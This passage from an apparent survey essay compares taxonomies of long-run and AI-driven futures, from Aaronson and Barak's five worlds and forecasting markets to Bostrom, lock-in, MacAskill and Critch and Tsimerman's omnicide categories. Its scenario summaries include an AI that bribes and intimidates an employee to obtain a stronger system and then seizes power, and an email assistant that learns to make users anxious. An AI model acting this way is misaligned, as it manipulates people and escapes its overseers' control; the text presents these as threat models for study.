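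Barak's later essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) covers only bad futures, in four families: catastrophic misuse of AI, loss of control over it, the concentration of power in a few people, and a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries. He says that these overlap, and adds a catch-all called "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to keep new models for itself, and a secret arms race with China follows until one side strikes first. If that war ended civilization, the outcome would count as Paperclipalypse in the 2023 flowchart, even though no AI had aimed for it.

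Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI turns out badly, it will be through a hot mess rather than any one of the four named families alone. He still finds his list useful because a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted users may prevent misuse, but it also concentrates power.

### Forecasts on the five worlds

Metaculus and Manifold have turned the list into forecasting questions. Metaculus collects probability estimates, and Manifold lets people bet with play money. The table shows the results in percent, with rows for the same site and question ordered from fewest participants to most.

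| Question | Participants | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 195 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.7 |
| Metaculus | 230 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Manifold, first market | 55 | 0.7 | 38 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
| Manifold, first market | 69 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Manifold, second market | 77 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |

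The Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* runs until the end of 2049. AI-Fizzle lost more than half of its support as the number of forecasters grew from 195 to 230. The totals alone don't show whether people changed their minds or the newcomers thought differently.

The Manifold figures deserve less trust. The first market, *Which AI future will we get?*, gives Paperclipalypse 30%, and the second, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, gives it 7%, although the options are the same and both markets run until 2150. In the first market, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% while the number of traders rose from 51 to 55. Traders have little reason to correct a bad price, because nobody betting today expects to collect in 2150 and a bet on extinction can never pay out. The creator of the first market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction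 market.

It also has a rule that if the future fits none of the five worlds, the market "resolves to the closest option I can round it to". In an edge case it may pay out on a mixture, such as half on Futurama and half on AI-Dystopia. The rule guarantees that somebody wins, but it makes the list exhaustive only by assigning every future to the listed worlds. A trader who expects something entirely different has to bet on whichever world the market's creator might think most similar, so nobody can tell from the prices how much the list leaves out. The second market relies on the opinions of Manifold's moderators. One trader asked what happens if there are several gods, some less benevolent than others.

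How the list is divided can also affect the probabilities people give. According to a note on another Manifold market, people have a known bias towards giving a category more probability when it is split into many parts. Here "AI doesn't fizzle" is split into four worlds, while AI-Fizzle is a single world. A person with no opinion might give each world 20%, as one reader of the original post feared. If the same person went through the flowchart question by question and gave each answer even odds, they would give AI-Fizzle 50% and each of the others 12.5%.

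A member of the Metaculus team proposed letting the inventors of the worlds decide which one had come about, and asked Aaronson to join a small panel that would later vote on it. Aaronson declined. Barak said he doubted Metaculus would survive if civilization didn't recognizably continue.

### AI-Fizzle after three years

AI-Fizzle is the only one of the five worlds that can already be tested against evidence, because in it AI progress stalls fairly soon. Progress hasn't stalled so far. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when the post appeared. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,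 and METR considers its tasks too short to measure reliably beyond that. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and OpenAI's newest flagship scored 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

In 2023 Aaronson gave a reason for keeping AI-Fizzle on the list, though some of his friends thought it too unlikely to include. Developers were already training AI on nearly the whole public internet, so if training data was the bottleneck, AI might never do more than recombine ideas it had already seen, and so might never discover revolutionary new science. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* mentions a result that counts against this. An OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. It is hard to see how a system limited to rearranging known ideas would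 have managed this, though one refutation isn't a scientific revolution and Barak has ties to OpenAI.

The economic side of AI-Fizzle has held up better. Aaronson and Barak also had in mind an AI that works but costs too much, or fails too often, to be worth using in most jobs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. Profits may lag because firms need time to reorganize around a new technology. But Barak's measure is GDP, so a world with brilliant models and rising benchmark scores would still count as a fizzle if output stayed flat.

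The definition depends on expectations, which have risen since 2023. If progress stopped tomorrow, investors might well call the result a disappointment, while a reader of the original post might see machines that prove hard theorems and think of Futurama.

Capability measurements also don't bear much on a fizzle caused by a political decision, which Aaronson and Barak raised as a question and left open. A trader on Manifold asked whether it would count as AI-Fizzle if humanity stopped trying to build superintelligence because of a third world war. The trader thought this fairly likely, because a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to avoid defeat. In that case, faster progress would make AI-Fizzle more likely.

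## Long-run paths of civilization: Bostrom and Baum

A world war that halted work on superintelligence might look like AI-Fizzle for a century, but the survivors' descendants could resume the work. Over a long enough period, such interruptions matter less than where civilization ends up. Nick Bostrom, founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, have both classified possible futures on this longer timescale. Superintelligence is only one of the technologies that matter in their lists.

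### Bostrom's two lists

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, outlines "four families of scenarios" and doesn't claim that they are exhaustive.

*Extinction* here means that humans die out within roughly 100,000 years without any meaningful replacement. Bostrom treats humans turning into a new species as a separate case. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gives humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who puts the odds of surviving this century at no better than even. Bostrom warns that such estimates may be biased, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

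In *recurrent collapse*, a worldwide civilization breaks down, recovers and breaks down again, indefinitely. This needs an oddly precise cause, one strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but too weak to kill everyone.

In a *plateau*, technology stays near its present level, or rises further and then levels off before it fundamentally changes human life.

*Posthumanity* is a condition in which technological or economic development has radically changed human life, for instance the size of the population, how long people live, or how much control they have over what they sense. It doesn't have to involve altering anyone's body or mind, and it need not be pleasant.

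Civilization might collapse once and never recover, even though some people survive. This possibility doesn't obviously fit any of the four. Bostrom says it would be an existential disaster, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would have this effect.

His 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", sorts only the futures that go permanently wrong. It relies on the idea of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. There are four classes:

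- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismal and can't be put right.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Three yes-or-no questions reproduce this list. Does humanity reach maturity? If not, does it survive? If it does reach maturity, are its prospects good at that point? If these questions have definite answers, every existential catastrophe falls into exactly one class, so the 2013 list comes much closer to a partition than the 2009 one. However, it covers only catastrophes and leaves out futures that go well.

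### Baum's four trajectories

Baum, Armstrong and twelve colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, study paths rather than end points. They define a long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. They "focus on four types", which leaves room for others.

In a *status quo* trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is into the distant future. In a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. In a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. In an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth.

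These descriptions overlap. A civilization could suffer a nuclear war, recover, invent superintelligence and settle other planets, which would fit three of the four. Some futures also seem to fit none. If people had fewer children each century until nobody was left, the status quo would not have persisted, but it would be a stretch to call the decline an event, and no breakthrough would have caused it.

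The table applies the definitions in all three papers to four outcomes of superintelligence.

| Outcome | Bostrom 2009 | Bostrom 2013 | Baum and colleagues 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with no AI left either | Extinction | Human extinction | Catastrophe |
| Disempowerment | Posthumanity, or plateau if the AIs freeze technology | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if the AIs freeze technology | Technological transformation, probably also catastrophe |
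| Goal capture that kills everyone | Extinction | Flawed realisation | Catastrophe, technological transformation and perhaps astronomical |
| Departure | Depends on what the remaining humans do | None, unless it ruins humanity's prospects | Status quo, or astronomical if the AIs count as part of civilization |

The three schemes classify the future in the third row differently. In this future, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and then spreads through the galaxy. The 2009 scheme counts this as extinction, because humans have died out and a paperclip maximizer is hardly a meaningful replacement. But the 2013 paper uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes the maximizer. Read literally, "humanity" has therefore survived, reached technological maturity and done something worthless with it, which is a flawed realisation. For Baum and colleagues, the same history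 involves great harm, a radical breakthrough and expansion into space. A forecaster who compared "extinction" figures across the three schemes without checking the definitions could miss most of the disagreement, or see disagreement where there is none.

Departure, in which the AIs leave for space and the humans stay home, doesn't fit well in any of these lists. Both of Bostrom's lists follow a single civilization, but departure results in two.

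### Why there might be only a few end states

None of these lists is presented as complete, but Bostrom argues that the number of long-run outcomes is small. His is the best argument of its kind because it is based on how civilizations change over time rather than on how many scenarios an author can imagine.

Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise over time. The chance that civilization is still in a pattern of recurrent collapse falls, because each cycle carries some risk of extinction and some chance of reaching posthumanity. If the combined chance of leaving the pattern is *p* in every cycle, the chance of still being in it after *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, this chance is 37% after 100 cycles and about 0.004% after 1,000. However small *p* is, the chance approaches zero as the cycles continue.

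As Bostrom states, the argument holds only if the chance of leaving the pattern does not shrink toward zero too quickly. If that chance is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chance that the pattern never ends is exactly one half. The chance of leaving could shrink in a similar way if each cycle used up more of the easily mined metals and fuel, so that each new civilization advanced less far than the one before. This is not obviously likely, but allowing more time does not rule it out.

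A plateau faces the same pressure, and Bostrom adds a more specific argument against it. His *technological completion conjecture* is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first where it is poured, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues.

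For a plateau to last, something has to stop technological development. Bostrom considers three possible obstacles. The first is the laws of physics, but they don't seem to forbid a posthuman condition. The second is technical difficulty, which would have to block every route at once, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and be impossible to break into manageable steps. The third is a decision by humanity to stop. Every country and underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce the decision might change life so much that the result would itself be posthuman.

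Posthumanity could in principle revert to an ordinary human condition. Bostrom suggests that the yearly chance of this may fall once civilization has spread to other planets and the dangerous technologies have already arrived. Baum and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that the present state is unlikely to persist into the distant future, partly because of astronomical processes. Over billions of years, the possible outcomes seem to narrow to extinction or technological maturity.

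The argument supports much weaker conclusions about any period that people now alive are likely to care about. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but suppose that it is 1% and that a cycle of collapse and recovery takes 1,000 years. There is then about a 90% chance that the pattern will last at least 10,000 years, the period that Tegmark's scenarios cover.

Bostrom also makes an exception for a very stable political system, which might sustain a plateau by using surveillance and control of the population to preserve itself. He conceded this only briefly in 2009, but work on what AI could do for such a regime has made the exception more important.

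### Lock-in

Lock-in is the process by which some feature of the long-run future goes from uncertain to settled, leaving far fewer outcomes with more than a trivial chance. Extinction is one example, and a world government that nobody can ever remove would be another.

The idea matters a great deal to people who think this century could shape the distant future, but for a while the argument for it was underdeveloped. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, admitted that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

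Riedel later co-wrote such a report, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three parts.

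An institution first has to remember what it is for. Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could store entire minds and consult them. It could also keep copying errors from building up by comparing several copies and using the majority version. If each copy of a number has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep others elsewhere.

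The institution's goals must also stay the same. An AI that learns for centuries might change its values. Possible remedies include restarting a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions, testing working AIs regularly and taking a majority vote among AIs with different experiences. An institution that feared change enough could halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part than of the other two, because they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. Stable goals also aren't enough unless people work out how to give an AI the intended ones. If they fail and keep building more capable AIs, the likely result is rule by AIs with other goals rather than a return to ordinary politics.

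Finnveden and colleagues list foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion among the things that have brought down governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. An institution that already dominated the world economy and ran on loyal AIs would have no foreign rivals, no ageing leaders and no soldiers who might change sides. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they cite, indicates though that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The main remaining threats would be alien civilizations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and unforeseen events in physics. Setting aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

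They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. But they give one reason to expect some stabilization. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Bostrom's argument about collapse has the same form.

All this supports half of the case for a short list. It explains how history could settle down, but it also greatly increases the number of states in which it could do so. *AGI and Lock-in* sets out five views of the distant future:

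1. Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
2. Competition will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces fastest.
3. Moral reflection will reliably lead it to some higher goal.
4. Its choices will never be predictable.
5. People can stabilize society in many different forms, so what happens early on decides which one lasts.

Each of the first three would leave a single destination. Finnveden and colleagues argue for the fifth. In their examples, an institution might enforce democracy, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion. Technologically mature civilizations could have any of these, and the list of such examples has no obvious limit.

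Lock-in also makes a plateau more plausible, though Bostrom expected one to become less likely with time. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay the same for millions of years if it were willing to give up growth and new technology. Such a civilization couldn't last forever on Earth, because the expanding Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years, but that is long enough for the outcome to deserve its own entry.

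The paper does leave open the possibility of a shorter list. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful institution would discover, then institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, and only those that refused to do it would remain different. The number of kinds of civilization that survive in the long run therefore depends partly on whether such truths exist, which is an unsolved question in ethics.

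### How good a surviving civilization would be

Even if humanity were certain to survive and reach technological maturity, the future might not be worth having. Two civilizations could both avoid extinction and become posthuman, with the same technology and the same trillions of conscious digital minds, yet those minds could be free in one and enslaved in the other.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks differences of this kind matter more than survival does. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, he separates the chance that humanity survives from how well it does if it survives. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives figures close to his views: humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but if it survives, the expected value of its future is less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one.

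If the chance of survival is exactly 80%, a future in which we survive is worth exactly 10% of the best possible one, and extinction is worth zero, then the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible if we survive, with no change in the risk, would raise it to 80%. MacAskill concedes that progress on the second task is probably harder, so the arithmetic shows only how much value each task could add.

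The low figure is the controversial one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a near-best future is a narrow target and that even a civilization with abundant resources could miss it through some moral catastrophe. They suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors, so that a poor result on one lowers the whole. A civilization that achieved half of what was possible on each of five factors would then get 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the best possible value, compared with 50% if the factors were averaged.

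The choice between multiplying and averaging is a moral one that technology forecasts can't settle. On a less demanding view, a world of plenty with freedom and very little suffering may already be close to the best, and most civilizations that survive might do fairly well. On MacAskill's view, most of them achieve only a tiny fraction of the value they could have. Either way, "humanity survives and reaches technological maturity" is too broad a category to tell us whether to hope for it.

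### Scales that leave nothing out

Rating futures by value is an easy way to make a list of outcomes complete. A scale from the worst possible future to the best covers every future, including those nobody has thought of, so the list doesn't need a catch-all category. This assumes that any two futures can be compared, which is doubtful if one has more freedom and the other less pain.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a scale of this sort. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" through neutral to "extremely bad". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely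 bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. The most widely quoted result comes from a different question, about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, the median answer to the same wording was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

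That question is also a partition, but it has only two parts: extinction or severe disempowerment, and everything else. A researcher's answer doesn't show which of the two disasters they have in mind. One who is worried that AI will kill everybody and one who is worried that people will live on as pets could both answer 10%.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. The sample came from people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and it probably under-represents the companies building the most advanced AI, because they now publish less there.

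The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. Respondents' median date for a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two milestones sound almost the same, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that AI optimists may be over-represented.

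The answer can depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly modified version of the extinction question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers did, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of expert knowledge.

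The main weakness of a value scale is that it doesn't describe the futures it ranks, and better sampling wouldn't fix that. "Extremely bad" could mean extinction, permanent slavery or a galaxy full of suffering, which call for different precautions. Respondents can also place the same future at opposite ends of the scale, as they probably would with Grosof's galaxy of happy AIs without people.

A single step can also cover worlds of enormously different value. Most respondents would presumably call a world without poverty, disease or war extremely good. On MacAskill's scale, the same world could have a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future. His scale can mislead in the other direction, because a tiny fraction sounds like a barren world. But according to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, our own world with all the harm and pain removed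 might score very low and still be a wonderful place to live.

One remedy is to combine a scale with a list of specific dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts, most of them from North America and Europe, spread their probabilities for 24 kinds of risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. A government can learn far more from this than from a single rating of the future. But the catastrophic level includes anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so it doesn't distinguish an expensive market crash from human extinction.

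## Five ways AI could kill everyone: Critch and Tsimerman's list

Many scientists have warned that AI could drive humanity extinct, and a common reply is "But how?" Critch and Tsimerman (2025) answer by describing five kinds of omnicide in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They don't present any of these events as inevitable, and they hope that describing them publicly will help people prevent them.

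Critch and Tsimerman describe five pathways to the same outcome, in which nearly everyone dies. Unlike Tegmark or Aaronson and Barak, they claim that their categories "are exhaustive", because "any omnicidal event will fall into at least one of them".

### The decision tree and its stories

Critch and Tsimerman classify the ways AI could kill everyone by who, if anyone, intended the deaths. The omnicide may be unintentional, or a state, some other institution, individuals or an AI may have intended it. They tell one story for each of these five categories.

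- *Unintentional.* Robots gain legal rights and votes, and after 2030 they do nearly all the work. Covering farmland with solar panels for the machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People no longer have the money or the votes to stop this, and most of them starve.
- *States.* Automation makes countries less dependent on trade, and they leave their defence to fleets of drones with fixed rules for when to attack. One violation sets off a counterattack, which sets off another, until a world war kills almost everyone.
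- *Institutions.* Robotics companies with their own mines, factories and robot fleets end up fighting governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and tries to trade its secret vaccine for safety. The bargaining fails, and most humans die.
- *Individuals.* Cheap simulations of the real world let people commit atrocities for fun. Groups that want humanity dead use them to rehearse a global attack until they have fixed every flaw in the plan, and then carry it out.
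- *AI.* A social media company's AI, which most people assume has no goals of its own, bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a far more capable system. The two AIs seize power with the help of human supporters. Once robots can run the economy alone, the AIs use the surviving people as building material and fuel.

### Whether anything falls outside the list

The first question covers every case, because the deaths either resulted from an intent to kill or didn't. The answer can still be hard to determine. Suppose the owners of some factories know that the fumes will eventually poison everyone, but keep the factories running for profit. They foresee the deaths without wanting them, and lawyers and philosophers have long argued about how much that differs from intent. Whoever classifies the case has to decide whether it counts as intent, but either answer puts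 it somewhere on the list.

The question of who had the intent is less secure. The four answers are complete only if nothing else can intend to kill.

A leaderless crowd may be an exception. Suppose AI-written rumours turn neighbours against each other in thousands of cities, and millions of people with cheap armed drones start killing without any organization or plan. No state or institution intends the killing. Every member of the crowd is an individual, but Critch and Tsimerman describe the "individuals" category as a relatively small group of people with AI assistants, so strictly the crowd has no category. This is easy to fix by letting "individuals" cover any number of people acting outside a state or institution.

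A merged group of humans and AIs is harder to classify. A company with both on its board counts as an institution, and a government that has merged with AIs counts as a state. But twenty people might have their brains linked to an AI, so that they and the AI make every decision together. If the group decided to kill everybody, though neither the AI nor any of the twenty would have decided this alone, the intent would seem to belong neither to human individuals nor to an AI. One could reply that anyone who takes part in such a decision shares the intent, which would put the case under individuals. That may be right, but it is a claim about how minds work and doesn't follow from the logic of the list.

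Critch and Tsimerman could avoid the problem by replacing "AI" with "anything else". The intent would then belong to a state, another institution, other humans, or something that is none of these, so the list would cover every case. But the last category would group an AI acting alone with linked minds and whatever nobody has thought of yet.

### Intent to kill some people

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if someone meant to kill only some people, as long as that intent led to the deaths of almost everyone. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another can still be guilty of murder.

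This makes the intentional categories broad enough to include an omnicide that nobody intended. In the story about states, governments want to defend their territory, and in the story about institutions, a company wants to protect its staff.

Some of the stories are also hard to classify under this rule. In the unintentional story, the machines kill violent protesters as pests. If the protesters could have saved the farmland, an intent to kill helped cause the famine, and the story doesn't fit its category. In the AI story, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who reject them, so many humans intend to kill well before the AIs turn on the survivors.

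Such cases can fit more than one category. Critch and Tsimerman put each case in the first category that fits, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. For example, if the armies in that war belonged to states, the AI story might have to move to the states category. This rule makes the categories mutually exclusive, so if they are also exhaustive, they form a partition.

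But the order of the categories affects how many histories each one gets. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 histories that end in omnicide. In 30 of them, both a state and an AI intend to kill. In 20, only an AI does, and in the other 50, no AI does. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, the AI category gets 20 of the 100. If AI came first, it would get 50, although the histories would be the same. A low figure for AI might therefore mean only that in most of the histories where an AI intended to kill, humans did too.

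### Five categories and countless scenarios

Even a perfect set of categories doesn't list the scenarios in each one. For example, someone could know that every animal either has a backbone or doesn't and still be unable to name a single species.

The unintentional category alone could include many different disasters. An AI-designed crop that feeds the whole world might fail everywhere in the same year. An automated attempt to cool the climate might cool it far too much. These disasters have little in common with the story about robots that vote, and a law against robot voters would not prevent them.

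Critch and Tsimerman write that human survival requires preventing all five pathways, though they don't claim that their list is complete. Survival does require this, but the statement can make the job sound like five tasks, when each category contains an unlimited number of possible events.

### Extinction without killing

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling births. They focus on killing because it is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologize in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. They also leave out solutions, which would raise political questions about who should hold power, and say little about the benefits of AI, which they expect AI companies' advertising to cover thoroughly.

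Humanity could go extinct through falling births, without omnicide, the killing of everyone. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to none in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. AI could contribute to such a decline. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes AI-made drugs and entertainment so addictive that people withdraw from ordinary life and have few children.

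An omnicide doesn't have to cause extinction either, because the definition includes killing *almost* all humans. If 99.9% of eight billion people died, eight million would be left. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it could reach eight billion again in about 700 years.

Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing everyone also prevents all future people from existing.

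In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres explains the disagreement by separating *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. Torres notes that some people object only to the suffering and early deaths in the process, so they would have little reason to object if everybody freely chose not to have children. Others also count the loss of future people, which could be enormous. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years.

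If Parfit is right, leaving out falling births and putting "all" and "almost all" under one definition are both serious problems.

### Whether AI successors would make a difference

The word "extinction" becomes ambiguous if AIs outlive us. According to Torres, most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Many futurists, like Bostrom in his 2013 paper, also count our successors as part of humanity, even if they are machines, though some require them to have a moral status comparable to ours.

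The technical terms don't fully solve the problem. In a 2023 Salon essay, Torres called the permanent disappearance of the species "terminal extinction" and its disappearance without successors "final extinction". But in a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used "terminal extinction" only for the case without successors. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers don't agree on what "humanity" means either.

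There is a serious argument that how bad human extinction would be depends partly on what succeeds us. If human beings are valuable because they think, love, make discoveries and enjoy their lives, then machines that did all this would preserve much of that value. The loss of future people might matter less if there were trillions of happy machines instead. Some writers go further and favour replacement. Torres cites Derek Shiller's article "In defense of artificial replacement" and adds that some people in the technology industry consider replacing our species a desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

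Torres calls this a "particularly insidious" form of pro-extinctionism, the view that our species should die out. Its supporters can sincerely say that they oppose human extinction, because they expect "humanity" to survive as machines. They may seem to agree with people who want to preserve *Homo sapiens*, although they want the opposite.

In an omnicide, machine successors would make up for less than the argument for replacement suggests. Billions of people would still die, and the machines' happiness would not compensate them. At most, successors could make up for part of the lost future, and probably only if they had experiences of their own. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a world in which everyone has moved into a computer and life looks delightful, but nobody feels anything. They think the risk is low because many philosophers believe such beings are impossible. But nobody has a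 reliable test for whether a machine has experiences, so accepting replacement now would mean gambling that our successors will have them.

Critch and Tsimerman don't separate omnicides that leave AIs behind from those that don't. Combining that distinction with the one between killing and dying out gives four cases:

| | AIs carry on | No AIs carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone dies by killing | The AIs use people as raw material and keep their economy going | A drone war destroys people and machines alike |
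| Humanity dies out without killing | AIs forbid people to have children, as in Tegmark's *Descendants* | People stop having children, and the machines later break down |

Their list covers only the top row.

### A complete list with six categories

Two years before his paper with Tsimerman, Critch had already helped write an exhaustive classification, and it had six categories instead of five. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harm that AI does to society as a whole, from mass unemployment to extinction. Critch's co-author is the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They sort the harm by who is accountable for it, using five questions:

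1. Did one unified group, such as a company or an army, create the AI? If not, the category is *diffusion of responsibility*. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes.
2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is *bigger than expected*. Researchers might generate hate speech to test a filter, for example, and accidentally leak it.
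3. If so, did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is *worse than expected*. An email assistant could learn to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions.
4. If so, did they intend harm? If not, it is *willful indifference*, as when a company ignores warnings from its staff because the harmful product makes money.
5. If so, were they acting for a government? If not, it is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, it is *state weaponization*.

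The method comes from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each yes-or-no question adds one end point to the tree, so a tree with five questions always has six end points.

"Many exhaustive taxonomies are possible", Critch and Russell write. One of their examples sorts cases by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every disaster, but nobody would learn anything from it. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful measures.

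Diffusion of responsibility draws attention to disasters that arise when many companies' systems interact, which rules for any single company might not prevent. Critch and Russell also include it as a hedge, in case the categories based on the creators' intentions miss something. They argue that an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was incomplete because it assumed that an AI's creators share one intention. Critch and Russell ask who built the AI, not who did the killing, so the leaderless crowd is not a problem for them.

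But focusing on the builders makes some cases ambiguous. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is someone adapting delivery drone software so that the drones carry explosives. The software's developers meant no harm, so the questions would lead to "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", unless the criminals count as the creators of the adapted version. People can therefore classify the same case differently even with a complete set of questions.

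Critch's two lists can also classify the same event differently. In his paper with Tsimerman, the AI that takes over the world has its own category. In *TASRA* it would probably count as "worse than expected", because the AI's makers wanted an entertaining social media feed. Both lists may be complete, so a list's completeness doesn't show that there are exactly five ways for AI to kill everyone, or exactly six.

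### Turchin and Denkenberger's grid

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing lists of AI risks, found that many are meant to cover everything but have overlapping categories, while others are short but incomplete. Critch's lists avoid both faults by using very broad categories, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger preferred detail.

They cover AI catastrophes that would cause human extinction or the end of civilization, and arrange several dozen scenarios on a grid. One axis lists eight levels of AI, from systems that can do only a narrow range of tasks to one that spans the galaxy. The other lists ten kinds of cause, including human error, terrorism, an AI with the wrong goals and the interaction of many agents. An arms race, for instance, could end in disaster even if every government acted sensibly from its own point of view.

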